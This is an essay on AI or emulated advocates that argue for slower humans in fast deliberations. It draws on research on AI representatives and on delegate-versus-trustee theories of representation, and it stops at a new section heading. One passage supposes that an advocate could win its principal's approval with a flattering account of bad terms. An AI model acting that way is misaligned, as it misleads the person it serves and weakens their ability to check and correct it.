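# Fast AI and emulated advocates for slower humans in deliberation

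## What a fast advocate is and why a slower person might need one

A fast advocate is an AI system or emulated mind that argues and decides for a person in a deliberation that moves too quickly for that person to follow. The idea appears in writing about the long-term future, where some participants in a moral or political debate may be software and may think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological human. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built related AI representatives to speak for people who are absent rather than slow.

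An advocate speaks on behalf of a person, called its principal. Some writers call the advocate a proxy. The speed ratio, k, is the number of hours of thinking or talking the advocate does in one hour of the principal's time. At k = 1, both work at the same speed. When k is high, a whole debate can finish before the principal has answered the first question. An emulation, meaning a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain, could in principle run at any ratio its hardware allowed.

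### Advisers, mediators, simulations and advocates

An adviser helps a person speak. It may look up facts, draft a speech or suggest calmer wording, but the person still makes the contribution. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions chat assistants of this kind, which improved people's perceptions of political conversations without changing their policy views.

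A mediator serves the whole group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI system that uses participants' opinions and critiques to draft statements the group might accept. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. But participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, so the process can't go faster than they do.

Researchers build "digital twins", simulations based on data about a person or a population, to test a proposal or predict a reaction. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) object in *Habermolt* that the people being simulated cannot see, approve or correct what these systems produce. The objection applies even to an accurate twin. Even if a twin predicts someone perfectly in March, a person who changes their mind in April has no opportunity to step in, as Low and Duys observe in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*.

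The advocate acts independently, as the simulation does, but stays in contact with the person it represents. Low and colleagues call this arrangement AI-delegated deliberation. A human supplies the views, an agent acts on them while the human is away, and the human can inspect and correct what the agent said. The "pluralistic agents" of Anthis and colleagues work similarly, with an agent interviewing a person and then speaking for that person in a group discussion. Both teams were concerned with scarce attention, since people cannot attend every discussion that affects them. Some discussions also need training they lack or information that a company or government will not release.

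Speed changes how useful each role is. A good adviser can improve what a slow person says, but the person still takes as long to say it. A mediator can only work with what the slow person has already contributed, which becomes outdated as the others talk. A simulation and an advocate can both keep up. The advocate's only advantage over the simulation is that its principal can correct it, and corrections take human time. Whether the same software with the same instructions is an advocate therefore depends on whether its principal can reach it in time for a correction to matter. If not, it is little more than a simulation that can vote.

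### How large the gap is

If the fast participants run k times faster than the principal, t hours for the principal are k × t hours for them. At k = 1,000, the principal's eight hours of sleep are 8,000 hours for the advocate, or about 333 days. A human who speaks for 20 minutes takes up about 14 days of the other participants' time, and a one-second hesitation takes up nearly 17 minutes.

Any time the fast participants allow as a courtesy shrinks by the same factor for the human. If they give a week's notice of a vote, measured in their time, the human gets ten minutes. An eight-hour sitting takes 29 seconds of the human's time.

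These conversions assume that the advocate has its own subjective time. That is reasonable for an emulation, which would have the same kinds of thoughts as a human brain, but faster. A language model has no comparable subjective time. It produces text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes nothing between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a waiting model as in "temporal isolation", meaning that it can count the tokens in a new message but cannot tell whether the user spent ten seconds or ten hours writing them.

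Models do roughly associate more text with more time. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no hints, accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%. In a harder version, the prompt gave token counts along with timestamps that contradicted them. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 94% of the time, while the two smallest models did so in fewer than 17% of cases. These models are now old, but an advocate still can't track how long its principal has been silent unless the system around it supplies a clock.

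For a language model, the sensible ratio compares how fast it produces words with how fast a human can read them. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol can generate up to 750 tokens a second in its fastest mode, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so this is roughly 33,750 words a minute. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. That makes k about 142 in the fast mode and about 10 at standard speed.

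Those figures are peaks, and the 33,750 words can include reasoning that nobody sees. Counting words also gives a padded speech more weight than a terse one, whatever the quality of the argument. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports generation up to eight times faster than that newer model's standard mode, but it gives no rate in tokens that we could convert to words and divide by 238. Still, measured in words, k = 1,000 is only about seven times what a customer of the August 2026 preview could get.

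### Decoupling deliberation from competition

A slower person could join a discussion after the faster participants had talked, as long as nothing important happened in the meantime. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a proposal that would roughly meet that condition.

Christiano distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation means figuring out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition means making money, running campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. AI will probably make competition faster and more complicated, and Christiano fears that this will force deliberation to keep pace, so that people end up with whichever beliefs spread best and hand power to whichever AI arrives first.

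Christiano proposes separating competition from deliberation. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, each hand the competing to an AI system that earns money for them and keeps them safe, while they talk at whatever pace suits them. When they know what they want, they tell the systems how to use the influence they have built up. Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they have settled what they want, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an edge later. Christiano's proposal assumes that the AI systems do what their operators intend.

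Under full decoupling, nobody needs an advocate in the deliberation itself, because the machines compete while the humans confer. The need arises when competition and deliberation can't be fully separated. Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is one obstacle. Alice and Bob must talk to learn from each other, but they can also use talk to manipulate, which gives each of them a motive to become smarter sooner than the other. The balance of power is another obstacle. If the two talk slowly while competition runs at full speed, one may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and they will have lost the chance to strike a fair bargain while neither knew who would win. Christiano suggests that they might quickly make a minimal agreement, such as a promise not to look at the result of the competition until they have reached a better agreement. He calls such devices weird and does not claim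 to have solved the problem.

A commenter pointed out another weakness in the scheme. In a strange enough situation, the operator may not know what he or she intends. The AI then has to ask, which restarts the deliberation that the scheme was meant to protect.

In another exchange in the comments, Christiano and a commenter discussed whether ships would leave for distant places before humanity had decided what to do with them. Christiano was not worried at first. He thought technologically mature minds might run a million times faster than biological ones, so they would reach the important agreements long before colonisation got far, and anyone could put a trusted delegate, perhaps an emulation, on every ship. The commenter replied that a deliberation with biological humans as a crucial input would not be that fast. Christiano agreed that it "is slow enough that it would need to happen late".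 He had been picturing a process of ten years or more, possibly a generation, and now doubted that the world would wait that long.

His best guess was that some people, perhaps many, would keep deliberating as biological humans on Earth for years or decades. Before that, agreements reached at high speed would spare them a huge competitive loss for being slow. He said this guess was not very likely to be right.

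People who take decades to think cannot help negotiate those agreements if fast minds finish the negotiation in an afternoon. They must either rely on the fast parties' goodwill or have someone who can keep up speak for them. So even a person who wants to do all the serious moral thinking slowly and in person has a reason to want a fast advocate.

Wei Dai doubted that deliberation sheltered from competition would go well. Dai argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or lived better. Without that pressure, the standards may drift as clothing fashions do, because people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are. Dai also asked what would motivate people to argue well once AI assistants take over the contest for resources, since so much of human talk is a bid for status and allies.

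Christiano had already granted that competition checks communities that reason badly, and that a decoupled world might let them devote enormous resources to projects that no one really likes. He and Dai disagreed about how much would be lost. Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid and a further 10% to harder ones. Neither estimate is based on data. Dai admitted to having no direct evidence of permanent backsliding and pointed instead to a recent decline in public argument, while Christiano saw little sign that such declines last. They disagree about whether people who have talked themselves into a bad idea eventually give it up when holding it doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

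If Dai is right, a fast assembly is at greater risk than a slow one, because at k = 1,000 it holds a thousand years of discussion for every year in which outside events could prove it wrong. In the exchange, Christiano worried most that people would lock in a poor view, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. Such a restriction would also protect a principal whose advocate had bargained badly overnight.

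### Ana and the outer planets

Suppose Ana lives at human speed and sits in an assembly whose other members all run at k = 1,000. The assembly is debating whether to settle the outer planets now or wait a century. On a scale from 0 (settle at once) to 100 (wait, without reservation), Ana is at 80.

There are arguments for views like hers. Christiano roughly estimated that, for space colonisation in general, each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value at stake, so a century's wait would lose one ten-millionth. One reason to wait less than 100 years is that others may take the best places first under a first-come, first-served rule. The other members may also experience the wait differently, because a century of calendar time is 100,000 years of their thinking.

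A debate that lasts a year for the members takes eight hours and 46 minutes of Ana's time. If she went to bed after the opening speeches, she could sleep through the vote. An advocate running at the assembly's speed could speak for her in every exchange, but it would go through most of a year of argument without hearing from her, and she would learn in the morning what it had agreed to on her behalf.

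She has to set the advocate's mandate, meaning its instructions and limits, in advance. If the advocate woke her with a question and she took one minute to answer, the assembly would wait 17 hours. So the mandate must cover offers that nobody has made yet, such as a wait of 30 years with half the planets left untouched, and must specify how far from 80 the advocate may move to get them.

The principal has to check what her advocate did, but she can't read the whole record. At k = 1,000, measured in words, one night's output from a single advocate would take her 1,000 eight-hour days to read. Even at the ratio of 142, that output would be about 16 million words. She also has to come back to do the checking. Low and Duys, whose agents worked for people under no such time pressure, concluded that getting users to come back at all was at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

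Ana also has to be able to recall the advocate, which means withdrawing its authority to act for her. If she finds something alarming at breakfast and thinks it over for an hour, the advocate has another 42 days of its own time to make promises. Recalling it prevents further promises but can undo earlier ones only if they were provisional, so the assembly has to settle whether they are before Ana goes to sleep.

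## Whether to send an advocate or speak for oneself

Before Ana writes any instructions, she has to decide whether to send an advocate at all. She could instead speak in the assembly herself, with or without an adviser's help, or give her views to one central AI that collects everyone's views and drafts the decision.

### What each option costs

Speaking for herself takes Ana the most time but leaves her in full control. Even if an adviser drafts her replies, she has to approve each one. Twenty contributions at three minutes each would take her an hour. An assembly at k = 10 would experience that hour as a ten-hour wait, which it might tolerate, but at k = 1,000 the wait would be nearly 42 days.

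An advocate shifts most of Ana's work to before the debate, when nobody is waiting. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation for them. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in personally. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer. The case for it is that there are too many bills for any citizen to form an opinion on each, or even to find the time to vote on them all. A citizen with too many bills to consider has much the same problem as one with too few seconds to consider each bill. In both cases, the owner can take back as much control as she likes, but the more she takes back, the more of her own time she needs.

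The central AI is the least work for Ana, who only has to answer its questions. After that she has no control, and nobody in the debate is on her side. People don't always mind this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews surveys of people who used the Habermas Machine, the mediator that drafts group statements. They usually felt they had affected the outcome, and almost never felt pushed towards a view. But they could criticise its drafts, which a sleeping principal can't do.

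Revel and Pénigaud argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that such a system should never make binding decisions. They think a group has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it, so an AI's synthesis can only be one reasonable picture of what the group wants. They compare it to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing the route. On this view, a central AI could show Ana's assembly where its members stand before they argue, but it could not replace the vote.

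### Which process people preferred

Anthis and colleagues compared three of these options in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each person went through three processes in random order, on different AI safety topics, and each time divided a budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less personal data to build AI, and giving people ownership of their data and paying them for its use.

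In the first process, direct discussion, the participant exchanged short messages with four AI agents playing other people. After each of three rounds, another AI, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget. In the second process, an agent asked the participant three questions and then took the participant's place in the discussion. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read interviews with four invented people and worked out the budget alone.

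Participants liked direct discussion best, rating it 7.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining fairness gap was not statistically significant.

The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire participants filled in after each process, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26/0.38 = 68%). The same calculation gives 58% for the ten-point scale and 40% for the ratings people gave while a process was under way. An agent therefore looked like a better substitute for speaking when participants judged it afterwards than when they judged it during the process.

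Poor representation does not seem to explain why people preferred to speak for themselves. They generally thought that their agent had described their opinions accurately and had said only things they would have said. When the researchers controlled for those judgments, the satisfaction gap barely shrank. Some participants complained of having "no agency", and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to represent themselves, including one who had trouble "keeping up with the AI bots". Those bots were instructed to write mostly 5 to 20 words at a time.

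The study did not test a speed gap, and the other discussants were all AI agents. People split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human discussion. The results suggest that Ana would rather speak for herself if she could. If the debate will end before she can type a reply, she can't take part directly, and the useful comparison is between an agent (6.9) and a central AI (6.1).

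### Which kind of help served people best

People may prefer a process that serves them badly. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared people's preferences with their results in a bargaining game, in which 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but players knew only their own values.

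Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. An autonomous agent, which Zhu and colleagues call a Delegate, made the move itself. They do not use the term in the sense used in political theory, where a delegate votes as the principal would. All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players chose on every turn whether to use them.

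When Zhu and colleagues asked which kind of help people would want if they played again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the autonomous agent. Another 15% chose the coach, and 21% wanted no AI. The results of the games were quite different:

| Help available | Share of players who preferred it | Group's gain over playing without AI, in percentage points of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 0.6 |
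| Coach | 15% | 2.6 |
| Autonomous agent | 19% | 8.4 |

Groups without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains. Zhu and colleagues attribute the autonomous agent's lead to a "human filter". The AI's offers created more value than people's own offers in all three games, but players with an adviser sent its offer unchanged only 71% of the time. Players with a coach kept their original offer 70% of the time, whatever the coach recommended.

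The evidence for that lead is suggestive at best. The 8.4-point gain had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons. It is also unclear whether the people who used the agent were the ones who benefited. In games where the autonomous agent was available, players who never used it to make an offer earned an average of 21.8% of the group's maximum, while those who did earned 20.1%. Players in games without AI earned 17.9%. These differences were not statistically significant after correction either, but they fit the agent's tendency to propose larger trades that were generous to the other side. An assembly might therefore welcome such an agent more than the person it represents would.

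The game also differs from a moral debate because the researchers fixed the value of every chip, so a player who rejected a better offer made a mistake. But if Ana rejects her adviser's draft on how much future people matter, she may be adding something the adviser didn't know. The study is most relevant to bargaining after she knows what she values, such as over how many years of waiting she would trade for how many untouched planets.

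It is harder to keep using an adviser when deliberation is fast. Players liked the adviser because it helped them while leaving them in control, and they kept that control by approving every move. This is easy over nine turns at human speed, but in a fast assembly each approval would hold up everyone else.

### Whether losers would accept the result

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. They accept that AI representatives that worked well could follow their principals' preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think that "the experiment is worth running". They still conclude that AI representation seems a bad idea on first principles. Their argument concerns citizens who could take part themselves, whereas Ana may have no way to take part except through an advocate.

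One of their objections is that when a language model turns people's views into a decision, the losers cannot inspect or repeat that step, or rule out bias or tampering. Everyone can understand a majority vote, and a person who saw a fair count and lost has some reason to accept the outcome.

This is a serious objection to a central AI that makes binding decisions. It is weaker against advocates, although Lazar and Manuali extend it to them. Advocates can decide by ordinary majority vote, and in the morning Ana can check how hers voted and whether the count was right. She will find it harder to see why it voted that way or what it gave up in bargaining beforehand.

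*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can come to accept a decision they dislike. The 181 participants considered proposals on work, such as a $30 minimum wage, and all received decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some could explore a display of other people's predicted positions and hear recordings of those people talking about their own lives. This group saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

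The experiment involved no advocates, and its decisions weren't binding outside it. But it suggests that losers can find reasons to accept a result by hearing from the other side, even without winning a concession. Ana could listen to a few members of the assembly over breakfast, and nobody would have to wait for her. The fairness ratings in the study by Anthis and colleagues are also encouraging, although they combine people who liked the final budget with people who didn't.

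If Ana sends nobody, she can lose without anyone having heard her case, and she would then have even less reason to accept the result. So despite the objection, she still has good reason to send an advocate, and to insist on a simple voting rule and a record of what the advocate traded away.

### Whether the debate would change the principal

Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part. Lazar and Manuali object that many AI representatives work from one early survey and treat a person's preferences as fixed. They accept that consulting the person repeatedly could solve this, but their deeper objection is that the person never meets anyone who disagrees. They think that seeing a question from an opponent's side and adjusting one's views in response is valuable in itself, and that a group can come to want something together this way.

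Anthis and colleagues measured how much participants changed their own budgets during each process. The average change was 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. The difference was statistically significant, but people represented by an agent still changed their budgets about 90% as much as those who spoke for themselves.

Ana shouldn't expect to keep 90% of the benefit. The participants rated the process after each round of their agents' discussion, so they were following it as it happened, but Ana would be asleep during hers. A change in someone's budget doesn't show whether that person understood the other side any better. Since the opponents were AI agents in both processes, neither tested the human encounter that Lazar and Manuali have in mind.

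A high speed ratio makes this objection stronger. By morning, the other members have had most of a year to persuade one another, while Ana's views haven't changed. She could read about 7,000 words of summary in half an hour. That might cover the main arguments, but she would miss the exchanges that changed people's minds. Even with a perfectly faithful advocate, her views would be further from the others' than they were the night before.

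The objection is a reason to hold some of the debate at human speed. It isn't a reason for Ana to stay silent rather than send an advocate, because silence would leave her just as far away. If the assembly paused for a week of Ana's time before its final vote, she could argue with other slow people and perhaps with a few members who had agreed to slow down. Members who kept running at k = 1,000 would experience that week as 19 years. An assembly of emulations might agree to pause its own hardware instead, if nothing outside it forced it to hurry.

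Lazar and Manuali add that people can't develop civic virtue by handing politics to an AI agent. None of these experiments tested that claim, and it is no weaker for people who are slow. Ana gets no practice in arguing while somebody else argues for her, but she would also get none if she lost her place in the debate, so she has to find it in a slower forum.

### Whether advocates would decide as wisely

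Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a debate among AI agents would keep what makes democratic decisions good. Democracies combine knowledge scattered among many people, make those people answer one another, and leave room for someone to propose an idea that nobody had considered.

One version of the worry uses Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority voting. If 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 advocates all run on the same model and always make the same errors, their majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single advocate. Real advocates would fall between these two cases, depending on how much of their judgment came from their principals.

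Anthis and colleagues found signs of sameness in a separate experiment without human participants. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed because the agents already agreed. Of the 1,000 final policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem, and only 10 penalised false reports or sabotage. Unusual ideas survived in a few groups, but the discussions had little of the conflict that Lazar and Manuali think draws out new information. A language model also simulated the people being represented, so they may have been too alike to begin with.

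*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares AI agents with people who took part in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built the agents from survey respondents' records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debating one another did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than a monologue did. However, each agent knew only a few facts about its respondent, such as age, occupation and party, and an advocate that had interviewed the person it represents would know more.

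A different kind of simulation gives reason to doubt that more voices always help. In *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*, Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026) modelled 169 simple simulated people trying to answer a yes-or-no question. There were 500 reasons, each a positive or negative number, and the right answer depended on whether their sum was positive or negative. Each person started with seven reasons.

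In full deliberation, one person at a time shared a reason with everyone. In the representative version, 13 groups of 13 talked separately for half the time. Each group's representative then collected seven of its strongest reasons, and the 13 representatives talked for the other half. Berger and colleagues measured how many participants ended up on the right side.

When people had unlimited memory and their reasons varied moderately in strength, representatives did about 4% better than full deliberation after five steps, but full deliberation did 4.6% better after 100 steps and 6.3% better after 1,000. When people could hold only seven reasons and tended to forget those that went against their current view, representatives did better even in long sessions, because the second stage restarted discussions that had become stuck.

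These results don't apply directly to personal advocates. Each simulated representative picked strong reasons from 13 people, while Ana's advocate has only Ana's. The simulated representatives also had no agenda of their own and passed on every reason without error. A fast assembly has plenty of time to talk, and if its members also remember what they hear, it resembles the long sessions in which full deliberation did better. The simulation therefore gives more support to an honest representative shared by a group of slow people than to a separate advocate for each.

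It doesn't support leaving slow people out, because in both versions everyone's reasons had some chance of being heard. If Ana stays silent, the assembly may never hear a reason that only she has. Lazar and Manuali's worry about wisdom therefore applies mainly to how the assembly is built. They suggest that AI representatives might recover some of democracy's strengths if they had a "virtual political sphere" to interact in. Creating one would take much more than training each representative well. Using different models and letting advocates return to their principals for new ideas might help, but neither would make an isolated advocate as inventive as an active citizen.

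### A short decision guide

The table below applies these findings to three speed ratios. The cut-offs are judgment calls because none of these experiments varied the speed ratio.

| Speed ratio | Low stakes | High stakes | When the principal's own learning matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Send an advocate, or give input to a central AI if time is short | Speak directly, with an adviser | Speak directly |
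| About 100 | Send an advocate | Send an advocate, and speak in person at planned pauses | Ask for longer pauses and use them to argue in person |
| 1,000 or more | Send an advocate or give input to a central AI | Send an advocate whose agreements stay provisional | Deliberate in a slower forum, with an advocate asking the fast assembly to delay its decision |

A central AI is an option only when the stakes are low, because Ana can't correct it once it has her answers. When the stakes are high, an advocate helps mainly because it can object while the terms are still open. Even if the assembly refuses both pauses and provisional agreements, an advocate is better than silence if the vote will bind Ana anyway. If she would be bound only by what her advocate accepts, she may do better to send one that can argue but can't agree to anything.

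Settling the outer planets is a high-stakes decision, and at k = 1,000 Ana can't follow the debate. She should send an advocate, ask that any agreements it makes be provisional, and set aside time to work out with other slow people whether her position is still 80.

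## Delegate or trustee: how much judgment an advocate may use

If Ana sends an advocate, she has to decide how far it may depart from what she told it. A delegate speaks and votes as its principal would. A trustee uses its own judgment about what is best for the principal or for everyone. Political theorists have argued over these roles for more than two centuries, mostly about members of parliament. Much of their work applies to an advocate, but a high speed ratio changes which role is workable.

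### Burke and the electors of Bristol

Edmund Burke became a member of parliament for Bristol in November 1774. His fellow member had just told the voters that their instructions should bind their representatives. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said a representative should give the voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

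Burke conceded that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason. He asked what sort of reason it could be when "the determination precedes the discussion" and the people who decide are perhaps 300 miles from those who hear the arguments. He also saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a meeting of ambassadors from hostile interests. If Bristol wanted something plainly against the good of the rest of the nation, he thought its member should not help Bristol get it.

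Ana is separated from the arguments by time rather than miles, and consulting her can take longer than consulting Bristol. If a letter took two days each way, a member who wrote home for instructions would wait four days for them. An advocate at k = 1,000 also waits four days, in its own time, if Ana takes just under six minutes to reply. If she has just gone to bed and sleeps for eight hours, it waits 333 days.

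Burke's claim that an assembly has a single interest is less useful to Ana. An advocate that accepted it would stop representing her whenever it thought her view was bad for the assembly. She and the other members also probably don't share one interest in a decision about waiting, since they would experience the wait so differently.

Burke acted on his principles, including over trade with Ireland, and the voters grew so discontented that he clearly could not win in 1780. He withdrew after six years as Bristol's trustee and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. At k = 1,000, an advocate gets through six years in about 53 hours of Ana's time, so it could make as many decisions as Burke did in just over two days.

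### Binding instructions and Pitkin's middle position

Defenders of binding instructions see the representative as a servant whom people send to do what they could have done themselves. On this view, the purpose is theirs, so the representative should not replace it. Most Western democracies abolished legally binding mandates long ago, as Andeweg and Thomassen (2005) note in *Modes of Political Representation*, but voters still tend to favour the idea behind them. In three Dutch surveys from 2002 and 2003, between 76% and 85% of voters thought it more important for politicians to translate citizens' views into policy than to seek support for their own party's views. Only 33% of Dutch members of parliament agreed in 2001.

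A delegate is especially appealing in a moral debate. Burke could claim to know more about legislation than a Bristol merchant did, but it is much less clear that an advocate knows better than Ana how much an untouched planet matters. Her 80 isn't a rough estimate of a number that the advocate could measure more accurately. A delegate is also easier to check, because Ana can compare its votes with her instructions.

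Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* shaped most later work on the subject, thought that each side was partly right. She rejected the view that representing someone means imitating them. In her example, a man goes to a financial conference in place of Jones, who is bad with numbers. If Jones were there, he would throw up his hands and probably make the wrong decision, but that is no reason for his representative to do the same. A perfect imitation of Ana at k = 1,000 would be just as useless, because it would ask for the weekend to think, as Ana would.

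Pitkin argued that a representative must itself act, yet the person represented must in some sense be acting through it. She concluded, in a passage that Andeweg and Thomassen quote, that there must be "no serious persistent conflict between them". The representative can go against the person's wishes, but only for a good reason based on the person's own interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin would judge representatives by the reasons they give for disobeying, but she never adequately explained how to identify the interests that would justify disobedience.

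A fast advocate makes "persistent" ambiguous. If it contradicts Ana from bedtime to breakfast, she may count this as one bad night, but the other members have dealt with the contradiction for 333 days and may have built agreements on it. The assembly's time is the better measure because the promises accumulate at that speed.

Most human representatives seem to work somewhere between the two roles. Researchers asked Dutch members of parliament whether they should follow their party's voters or their own judgment. Between 1972 and 2001, the share choosing their own judgment fell from 71% to 40%, while the share answering that it depends rose from 22% to 40%. Some members objected to being asked to choose.

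### Rehfeld's three distinctions

The Dutch politicians may have struggled because the question combines several others. Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) argues that the usual debate treats three distinctions as one. The first is the representative's aims, or whose good it pursues, such as everyone's or only that of the people it represents. The second is the source of judgment, which can be the representative or the people represented. The third is responsiveness, or how far the prospect of reward or punishment influences the representative. Two answers to each give eight types of representative rather than two.

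Four of the eight use their own judgment, so all of them could pass for trustees. They would treat Ana quite differently:

| Whose good it pursues | Does the threat of dismissal move it? | What it might do for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | No | Vote to settle at once if it thinks that best overall, even if she is sure to dismiss it |
| Everyone's | Yes | Favour settling at once, but hold back when it expects her to dismiss it |
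| Ana's | No | Accept a compromise that it thinks good for her, even if she is sure to be angry |
| Ana's | Yes | Look for a compromise that is good for her and that she will also forgive |

Burke is close to the first row. He put the nation's interest above Bristol's, and he lost his seat rather than follow instructions. Someone can accept Burke's point about hearing the arguments first without accepting the rest. Ana can let her advocate use its own judgment while requiring it to stay on her side.

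To serve Ana in a moral debate, an advocate has to pursue what she values, which includes the good of other people as she understands it. Her 80 is a view about what everyone should do with the planets, and she may gain nothing personally from the wait. An advocate that took "Ana's good" to mean her comfort could trade away her whole position for a generous pension and consider that a success.

### Which of Mansbridge's forms an advocate could take

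Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, distinguishes four forms of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In one of them, promissory representation, voters judge representatives by their campaign promises. An advocate with a written mandate fits this form well, and Ana can check what it does against the text, but a promise only helps with questions that somebody thought of in advance.

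An anticipatory representative acts on what it expects voters to reward at the next election. Ana's advocate would do this if it spent the night looking for terms she would approve in the morning. This approach suits an assembly whose agreements stay provisional until principals ratify them. But an advocate can also win her approval with a flattering account of bad terms, and she won't have time to check it against the full record.

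Gyroscopic representatives act on principles and ideas about people's interests drawn from their own experience. An emulation could do this much as a human politician does. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is its model prior, the position it takes when it represents nobody. A model acting on its prior would represent Ana only where that position matched hers.

In surrogate representation, a legislator represents people in other districts. Ana's advocate can't be her surrogate, because she appointed it, but it could be a surrogate for slow people who have no advocate. If Ana sent nobody, she might have to hope for a surrogate, and she couldn't instruct or dismiss it.

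Mansbridge also contrasts two ways of keeping representatives faithful. Under the sanction model, voters monitor, reward and punish a representative whose interests differ from theirs. Under the selection model, they choose someone who already has reasons of their own to do what the voters want. Speed favours the selection model, because if Ana waits until breakfast to punish the advocate, most of a year has passed for it. Punishment also deters only an advocate that cares about keeping its position, which a language model may not. Ana therefore depends heavily on having chosen well, and she has to choose before she has seen the advocate deal with anything unexpected.

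### Why speed pushes delegates towards trusteeship

Andeweg and Thomassen classify representation by who takes the initiative and by whether voters exert control beforehand or afterwards. Delegation, in their terms, starts from the voters' own views and relies on control beforehand. It makes two demanding assumptions, that voters already have stable preferences and that the political agenda is predictable. Ana's preferences may well be stable overnight, but she can't predict a year of other people's arguments.

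Some simple arithmetic shows how speed matters. Suppose that a new argument, one that Ana's instructions don't cover, comes up every g hours of the assembly's time, and that she needs a hours of her own time to answer it. Her answer costs the assembly k × a hours. She can keep up only if that is less than g, so a strict delegate can work only when k is below g/a. If a new argument comes up once a week in the assembly's time, g is 168 hours:

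| Ana's time to answer | Highest speed ratio for a strict delegate |
|---|---|
| One minute | 10,080 |
| One hour | 168 |
| Eight hours, because she is asleep | 21 |
| Three days, because she wants to think | About 2 |

The weekly rate is an assumption, and a livelier debate would lower every figure in the table, but the differences between the rows don't depend on it. At k = 1,000, Ana could answer a one-minute question every ten minutes while she is alert and still have a true delegate. But moral arguments rarely take only a minute to answer, and a person who needs three days to think about them can't keep up with an assembly running at even three times her speed.

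At k = 1,000, about 48 new arguments would come up during one night's sleep. A strict delegate could respond by stalling. Under majority rule, stalling forfeits Ana's vote. If decisions must be unanimous, one sleeping person can delay everyone else for most of a year of their time, and they will look for a way to exclude her.

The delegate could instead keep repeating that Ana is at 80, whatever anyone says. This is the fixed verdict that Burke complained about, and it still requires some judgment. If the motion changes from waiting a century to waiting 60 years and then settling two planets, the delegate has to decide whether Ana's instructions still apply. Or it could guess what she would want, but then it is already using its own judgment, without any limits she has set on it.

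A trustee can answer all 48 arguments, but Ana sees how it used its judgment only afterwards. This is close to what Andeweg and Thomassen call accountability, in which representatives take the initiative and voters judge them later. Of their four modes, it requires the fewest assumptions, and the agenda need not be predictable. But voters must have someone else to choose, and the representative must want to stay in office. Speed therefore shifts Ana's control from before the trustee acts to afterwards, when she has to rely on sanctions that may not affect a machine.

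The assembly's rules, as well as its hardware, push advocates towards acting as trustees. If the members agree to postpone new arguments until Ana is awake, her advocate can work as a delegate at a much higher speed ratio. If they don't, it will have to act as a trustee to do anything useful, even if she calls it a delegate.

### Asking a model of the principal

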